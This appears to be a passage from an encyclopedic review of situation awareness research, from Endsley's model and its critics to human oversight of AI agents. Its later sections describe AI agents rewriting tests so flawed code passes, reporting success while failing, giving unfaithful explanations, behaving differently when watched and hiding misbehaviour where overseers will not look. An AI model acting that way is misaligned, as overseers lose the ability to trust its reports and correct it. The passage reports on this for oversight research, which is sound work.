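In *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, Stanton, Salmon and Walker explain a theory in which SA emerges as people and devices exchange information, each holding a different part of the picture. When air traffic control gives an instruction, both pilots hear the same words, but the one flying and the one monitoring use them for different purposes and understand them differently. Under this theory, the pilots' pictures must be "compatible" but need not be identical.

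Endsley's account of teams is closer to this view than the argument suggests. She also expects team members to know different things, and asks them to have the same SA only where their jobs overlap. Her main disagreement with the critics is over whether a machine can be aware of anything.

Stanton and colleagues use the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. In their account, the aircraft's systems were "not aware" of its speed, so the autopilot disconnected. The crew then didn't know why it had disconnected or what control inputs the aircraft needed. An analysis of the pilots alone would miss what led to the disconnection.

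Endsley replied in 2015 that displays and computers are only sources of SA: "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness' of the situation or of anything else." She also saw a practical danger that, if awareness can be located anywhere in the system, a fact stored in a computer might seem good enough even when the person who has to act on it has never seen it. Van Winsen and Dekker thought this misread the theory, which concerns what people and tools achieve together.

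Endsley's warning matters for anyone designing a display, because a pilot can't act on a speed reading that stays inside a computer. But her model also allows an investigator to ask why the reading never reached the pilot, which is the central question in distributed SA. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call "awareness". Measurement is a more serious problem for distributed SA, because a map of who held which information and who passed it on has no obvious correct version to compare it with, whereas researchers using SAGAT can mark an answer wrong.

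Stanton and colleagues recommend individual models for stable tasks with a known right answer, such as a pilot's preflight checks, and systems models like their own where many people and machines interact. They also cite studies that link distributed SA to success at a task. Stanton or Walker is an author of several of these studies, so the evidence has the same weakness as much of the early work on Endsley's model, which came largely from her own circle.

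### Roads, control rooms, networks and wards

Endsley recorded her own experiences with the automated features of a Tesla Model S over six months and published them in 2017 as *Autonomous driving systems*. She described confusion about which mode the car was in, gaps in her mental model of the system, and a greater temptation to let her attention wander. The study took place on real roads, where traffic can't be paused to question the driver. But it involved only one car and one driver, who was also the author of the theory, and she called it preliminary. It can suggest what to test, but it can't show how common these problems are among drivers who don't know about mode confusion.

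The best-known measure for process control is the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), which Hogg and colleagues published in 1995 after work at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. It adapts SAGAT to nuclear plants, where operators follow slow trends more than moving objects. Operators compare a pressure or temperature with its recent and normal values and predict how it will change. SACRI shows that SAGAT can work outside aviation. However, it is a tool for evaluating control rooms, and a different kind of study would be needed to show that operators run a plant more safely after a redesign based on SA.

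The evidence in cybersecurity is thin. Endsley's contributions include a 2012 conference presentation and a 2014 book chapter with Erik Connors, "Foundations and challenges", according to SA Technologies' publication list. Judging by their titles, neither appears to report an experiment. Measurement is also harder in this field, because SAGAT compares people's answers with the true state of the situation, and during a live attack nobody may know what the intruder has reached.

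Hospitals have tried using SA to change how staff work. *Improving Situation Awareness to Reduce Unrecognized Clinical Deterioration and Serious Safety Events* (Patrick Brady and colleagues, 2013) describes one such effort at a children's hospital. Staff looked for five warning signs, including a family's concerns and a clinician's gut feeling that something was wrong, and discussed the patients at risk in short meetings three times a day. Brady's team counted transfers to intensive care in which the child needed urgent treatment, such as a breathing tube, before the transfer or within an hour of arrival. The rate of these transfers fell from 4.4 to 2.4 per 10,000 days of care on ordinary wards.

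That result is worthwhile for the children but is weaker evidence for the model, because there was no control group and several things changed at once. The team also classified these transfers as "unrecognized situation awareness failures" based on the treatment the child needed, without testing what the staff knew, so Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies almost word for word.

Schulz and colleagues name two other interventions that reduced deaths and adverse events: the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist and a drug administration system that gives spoken prompts. They interpret both as ways of improving SA, since the checklist makes a team share information and the prompts help an anaesthetist notice it. This is plausible, but anyone who thinks communication prevents mistakes would have predicted the same benefit without Endsley's three levels.

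### Do the measures predict performance?

Endsley has published two meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of many earlier ones. The 2021 one compares SAGAT with the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), an alternative developed by Francis Durso, who worked on the 1998 controller study. SPAM leaves the displays on and measures how quickly the operator answers, on the theory that a good operator may not memorise an altitude but will know where to find it quickly. Endsley concluded that SAGAT was sensitive, reliable and able to predict performance. She invented SAGAT, so a similar comparison by someone else would be stronger evidence.

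Endsley's 2020 meta-analysis looks at whether people's ratings of their own SA match what they know. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), a review for people who test military systems, summarises its finding that scores on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a popular questionnaire, don't predict scores on objective tests such as SAGAT. This makes sense because someone who has missed an aircraft usually doesn't know they missed it.

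Bakdash and colleagues (2022) instead compared SA measures with performance. According to the same review, they found that SART predicts performance "significantly, but weakly", meaning that the link is unlikely to be due to chance but is small. A correlation of 0.2, for instance, would account for just 4 per cent of the variation in performance. The Mission Awareness Rating Scale, on which soldiers rate themselves at each of Endsley's levels, did not predict performance, but two scales on which an observer rates the operator did.

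The assessment of SART therefore depends on the comparison, since it fails against objective tests of SA but has some value as a predictor of performance. One explanation is that SART mostly measures workload, as critics often argue, and that overloaded people perform worse. Interpreting the success of the observer scales also calls for caution. An observer who has just watched a platoon leader win an engagement may rate that leader's awareness highly because of the win, and the rating will then appear to predict it.

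A weak link between SA and performance doesn't refute Endsley, who has always said that good SA makes good results more likely without guaranteeing them. But if the theory is compatible with a strong link, a weak one and sometimes none, performance data can't do much to test it. Supporters would need to say in advance how strong the link should be for a given task, and for which of the three levels of SA.

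The newest synthesis, *Measuring Situation Awareness* (*Human Factors*, 2026), is a review of systematic reviews. It covers SA measures across many fields and focuses on their psychometric properties, such as whether each one gives consistent results and measures what it is meant to. Such a review can help a researcher choose between SAGAT and a questionnaire. But it has the same gaps as the studies it draws on, and the same experiment can count more than once if several of the reviews include it.

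## Use in debates on human oversight of AI

### Out of the loop

Endsley's argument about AI goes back to a 1995 experiment. She and Esin Kiris gave people a car navigation task and compared five ways of sharing it with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules and was the AI of the time. Under manual control, the participant chose the route alone. With decision support, the system made suggestions and the participant decided. In the "consensual" condition, the system chose a route but needed the participant's agreement to proceed. In the "monitored" condition, it proceeded unless the participant vetoed its choice. Under full automation, the participant could only watch.

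When the expert system failed, participants who had to resume the task after automation took longer to decide than under manual control, and the delay was associated with lower situation awareness. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. The loss of awareness was mostly at Level 2, meaning that participants had kept track of the basic data but understood less of what it meant for the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people think less about information they only watch.

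The delay can be fatal in a cockpit. *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (Endsley, 2000) describes a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia. The crew entered "R" in the flight computer to select a beacon called Rozo, but the database used "R" for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The crew took over a minute to notice the turn and several more to work out what had happened. They corrected the course but kept descending, apparently unaware of how close the terrain was.

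Endsley and David Kaber also studied which parts of a job a machine should take. They divided a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and defined ten levels of automation by assigning each part to the person, the computer or both. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they had thirty people work on a simulated control task in which the automation sometimes failed. Automating implementation helped most while the automation worked, but it slowed recovery after a failure. People were slowest to recover when the system let them queue tasks in advance. AI agents work through long plans in a similar way, so people overseeing them may have the same problem.

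However, SA was higher when the selection of options was automated, so Endsley's own data do not show awareness falling steadily as automation increases. Later evidence is also mixed. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation improved routine performance but worsened SA and performance after failures. In 2020, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that they had not found this trade-off among professional operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulators.

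### The automation conundrum

Endsley generalized the experimental findings in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). Her "automation conundrum" is that as automation becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it have lower situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over when it fails.

A year later, Endsley applied this to self-driving cars in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018). She noted that Google's test cars drove 1,244 miles per "disengagement" (when the automation stops driving) in 2015 and 5,596 by 2017. American drivers averaged about 490,000 miles per crash. She argued that drivers had to stay alert and able to intervene until the cars outperformed people. A disengagement is usually much less serious than a crash, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. Waymo, which took over Google's project, has since removed the driver from many of its cars,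 which avoids the conundrum by no longer relying on the driver as a safeguard.

Better automation can still make a system safer under Endsley's automation conundrum. Suppose an AI fails in 100 of 10,000 tasks and its overseer misses a fifth of the failures, so 20 get through. An improved version fails only 10 times, but its overseer has relaxed and misses six. The overseer is now three times as likely to miss a failure, yet fewer failures get through. But it would be a mistake to give the improved AI riskier work on the assumption that the overseer still catches four failures in five.

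The argument reached policymakers through the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory by a committee that Endsley chaired. Its chapter on SA opens with her definition. According to the report's summary, showing people what an AI is doing in real time can compensate significantly for being out of the loop. Endsley also recommended the report to NIST for its AI risk framework, but her comments are not evidence that NIST used it.

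The National Academies committee also called for shared SA between people and "AI teammates", covering their surroundings, their tasks and each other's performance. This is hard to reconcile with Endsley's 2015 claim that objects cannot be aware. Perhaps she means only that the machine should hold information that matches the person's, which is close to what supporters of distributed SA had been saying.

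Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) extends a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation leaves people to handle emergencies while depriving them of practice. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, presented Endsley's five ironies to its industry in *Five AI paradoxes*. One of them, that AI is still not very intelligent, has dated quickly. The other four get worse as AI improves. People find it harder to understand an adaptive system, to compensate for its shortcomings and to see its limits and biases, and when a system communicates naturally, they find it harder to judge how far to trust it.

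### Testing the argument on AI agents

The conundrum assumes that people stop paying close attention to a system they have come to trust. Some evidence suggests that this happens to people who supervise AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study of experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The paper also describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop looking closely at the permission requests they approve. Boredom is part of the cause, but so is overload, because agents often produce text and code faster than anyone can review it.

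Another assumption is that someone has to take over quickly. An agent can delete files or make a payment in seconds, and in those cases speed matters as much as it did near Cali. But much of a coding agent's work remains a draft until someone accepts it, so a reviewer who needs an extra hour to understand it loses only that hour. Whether the reviewer finds the mistake at all then matters more than the delay that Endsley and Kiris measured.

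An AI agent's failure may be harder to find than that of the expert system in the 1995 study, which plainly stopped helping. An agent can fail while continuing to work and reporting success.

Endsley's argument also assumes that the overseer could do the job without the machine. Developers now use agents to write code in programming languages they barely know, and keeping them engaged will not give them skills they never had. Existing skills may fade too. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of colonoscopy in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unaided examinations before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. Loss of skill also differs from loss of SA, since a fully attentive doctor can still fail to recognise a growth.

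### Supervising a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to stop an online shop from charging some customers twice. The agent edits the payment code, runs the tests and asks for permission to run a clean-up script. The table shows what the developer needs to know at each level.

| Level | What the developer needs to know | A question to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Perception | The agent changed three files, including a test. All tests pass. The script will run on the live database. | Which files did the agent change? |
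| 2: Comprehension | The new code rejects a second payment of the same amount within an hour, so it also blocks customers who mean to buy the same thing twice. The original test would have caught this, but the agent rewrote it. | What happens if a customer places two identical orders? |
| 3: Projection | The script will delete past "duplicates", including records of real purchases. | Which records will be missing after the script runs? |

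A developer who has noticed only that all tests pass will probably approve the script. One who understands the new rule may still approve the script without realising that it will also apply the rule to old records.

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory used Endsley's three levels to specify what a machine should display. In their 2014 model of agent transparency, the agent shows its goals, plans and current actions at Level 1, its reasoning and constraints at Level 2, and the outcomes it expects, with their uncertainty, at Level 3. For the shop, Level 3 would include how many records the script will delete. In a 2016 experiment on managing unmanned vehicles, Chen and others found that operators given more of this information were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, without taking longer or reporting more workload.

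Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied Endsley's levels to people who receive explanations of an AI's behavior. Their framework covers whether a person knows what the AI did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in a different situation. They recommend testing this knowledge with questions modelled on SAGAT, a more demanding test than asking people whether an explanation was satisfying.

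*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) describes an online experiment in which drivers received explanations of an automated car's behaviour that covered perception alone, perception and comprehension, or all three levels. A control group received none. Trust was highest among drivers whose explanations covered perception and comprehension. But an overseer sometimes needs to trust a machine less, so greater trust does not show that an explanation is better for oversight.

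An AI agent's explanations of its actions can also be unreliable. They come from the same system that took the actions, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which models' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their behaviour. An experimenter can check which files the agent changed against a log, and can find out which records will disappear by running the script on a copy of the database, but nobody has a reliable way to check why the agent rewrote the test. A developer might therefore repeat the agent's false explanation and receive full marks at Level 2.

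### Oversight research in 2026

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them. They cite Endsley and Kiris for the out-of-the-loop problem and Endsley's 1995 theory article for the meaning of situation awareness, which they define as perception and comprehension. They leave out projection, although their list of an overseer's duties includes foreseeing the consequences of an agent's actions.

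Mitchell and colleagues go beyond Endsley in suggesting that the overseer's decline could change the AI. If developers train an agent by treating users' approval as success, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans. Those would make the next overseer's job even harder. The mechanism is plausible, but their position paper does not demonstrate the full loop.

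Their remedies include asking users to record their own view before seeing the agent's, giving them regular breaks and making them do some work without AI. They also suggest "canaries", known errors that an employer plants in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of fake threats into X-ray scans. Canaries have a known right answer, as SAGAT's questions do, but they don't require anyone to stop work. However, they measure only whether the overseer caught the error, and a miss could come from failing to see it or failing to understand it.

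SA has a smaller role in the framework that Gaube, Langer and colleagues present in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). They cite a 2023 work by Endsley for the new challenges that AI brings and the point that people need enough situational awareness to take over safely when an AI fails. But they use signal detection theory, which studies how people distinguish meaningful signals from noise, to explain how overseers spot faulty output. Overseers need to have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Noticing and interpreting resemble Endsley's Levels 1 and 2, but Gaube and colleagues derive them from other theories of perception and judgement. They list SA only among the things that enable a person to intervene, along with authority, skill and willingness.

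Unlike Endsley's three levels, signal detection theory can separate an overseer's ability to detect errors from their caution. A radiologist might catch 80 per cent of an AI's errors and wrongly reject 20 per cent of its correct results, while a colleague catches 95 per cent of the errors but wrongly rejects half of the correct results. The theory's measure of sensitivity, *d′*, converts each person's two percentages to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the score for wrong rejections from the score for caught errors. It is 1.68 for the radiologist and 1.64 for the colleague. They are about equally good at telling errors from correct results, but the colleague is more willing to reject the AI's results.

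Gaube and colleagues also include oversight that takes place over days or weeks. A radiologist can correct the AI's reading of a single scan, but a gradual decline in the AI's accuracy may be visible only in data from many patients. Because Endsley's definition refers to a limited volume of space and time, it fits the radiologist's work better than that of a safety officer who reviews those data.

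Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, consider a submarine technician who handles weapons and sonar contacts and who, under their proposal, would also monitor cybersecurity alerts for nearly a thousand network nodes. They cite Endsley's 1995 article for the narrow point that perception can fail "with no outward sign" when an overloaded technician never notices a genuine alert. They also cite her work with Kaber on adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine as demands change.

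Conklin and colleagues' proposed system would estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records. More than 15 sonar contacts, or three manoeuvres in an hour, would count as high load. Under high load, the system would hold back low-value alerts, but it would interrupt more readily when open communications exposed the submarine to attack. If it misclassified a real intrusion as unimportant, the technician would have no chance to perceive it, so Conklin and colleagues would keep withheld alerts for audit and require the technician to review a sample. They have not yet tested whether the submarine's data can predict how well someone reviews alerts.

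### European rules

Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 14 of the AI Act will require providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Monitoring and interpretation correspond roughly to Levels 1 and 2 of Endsley's model. The article does not explicitly require overseers to predict what the system will do next, though knowing its limitations would help them do so.

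Overseers must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. The Act calls this "automation bias", a term from research on people and automation, but not one of Endsley's levels. Neither Article 14 nor the recital that explains it mentions situation awareness or Endsley, so the resemblance to her model is not enough to credit her with any of the article's requirements.

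In a 2024 concept paper giving guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks applicants to design AI that strengthens the user's situation awareness and supports "shared situation awareness" between the user and the system. The paper calls the machine's own picture of events "situation representation" and uses "awareness" for the machine only when it is shared with the user. EASA's pilot competencies already included situation awareness, so the term's appearance in the AI guidance is weak evidence of new influence from Endsley.

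### Doubts about the overseer

Some researchers doubt that better SA would make human oversight adequate. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He warned that the policies can legitimise faulty algorithms, and proposed that agencies be required to show evidence that oversight works before relying on it. Experts at workshops held by the National Academies, which had published the report of Endsley's committee, expressed similar doubts. According to TechTarget's *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say*, one concern was that people might be more prone to misjudgement than the systems they oversee.

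Some experimental evidence supports that concern. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI performed worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. When the AI was better than the person, the combination tended to perform worse than the AI alone. The experiments covered many kinds of collaboration, so they don't show that every human check is harmful. But better SA would not necessarily solve the problem, since an overseer can understand an AI's recommendation and still be wrong to overrule it.

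Mitchell and colleagues think that oversight can work, but that better explanations and logs will not be enough. Explanations require critical thinking that prolonged use of AI may weaken, and they can make people trust a wrong answer more. A better screen cannot relieve the fatigue of a long session. Employers would also have to change schedules, training and incentives. Someone paid per approval, for example, will have little reason to use even an excellent display.

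### The other "situational awareness"

In AI safety, "situational awareness" usually means a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, including whether someone is testing it. Ajeya Cotra used the term this way in a 2022 essay on how AI might overpower people, as did Richard Ngo and colleagues in a paper on alignment the same year. Berglund and colleagues (2023) built on that usage in *Taken out of context*, where they call a model situationally aware if it knows that it is a model and can recognise whether it is in testing or deployment. Laine and colleagues (2024) later created a benchmark of more than 13,000 questions to measure this knowledge.

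These definitions contain nothing distinctive of Endsley's, such as the three levels or the "volume of time and space". The term "situational awareness" was also in wide use by then, so the shared name is poor evidence that she influenced this line of research. Her model describes an operator's awareness of a machine and its surroundings, whereas these definitions concern the machine's own knowledge, which may include knowledge of the operator.

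An AI agent's situational awareness can undermine its human supervisor's. At Endsley's Level 3, the supervisor predicts what the agent will do, partly from its past behaviour. If the agent can tell when someone is watching, that behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do unobserved. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related danger, in which an agent predicts what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and confines its misbehaviour to those areas.
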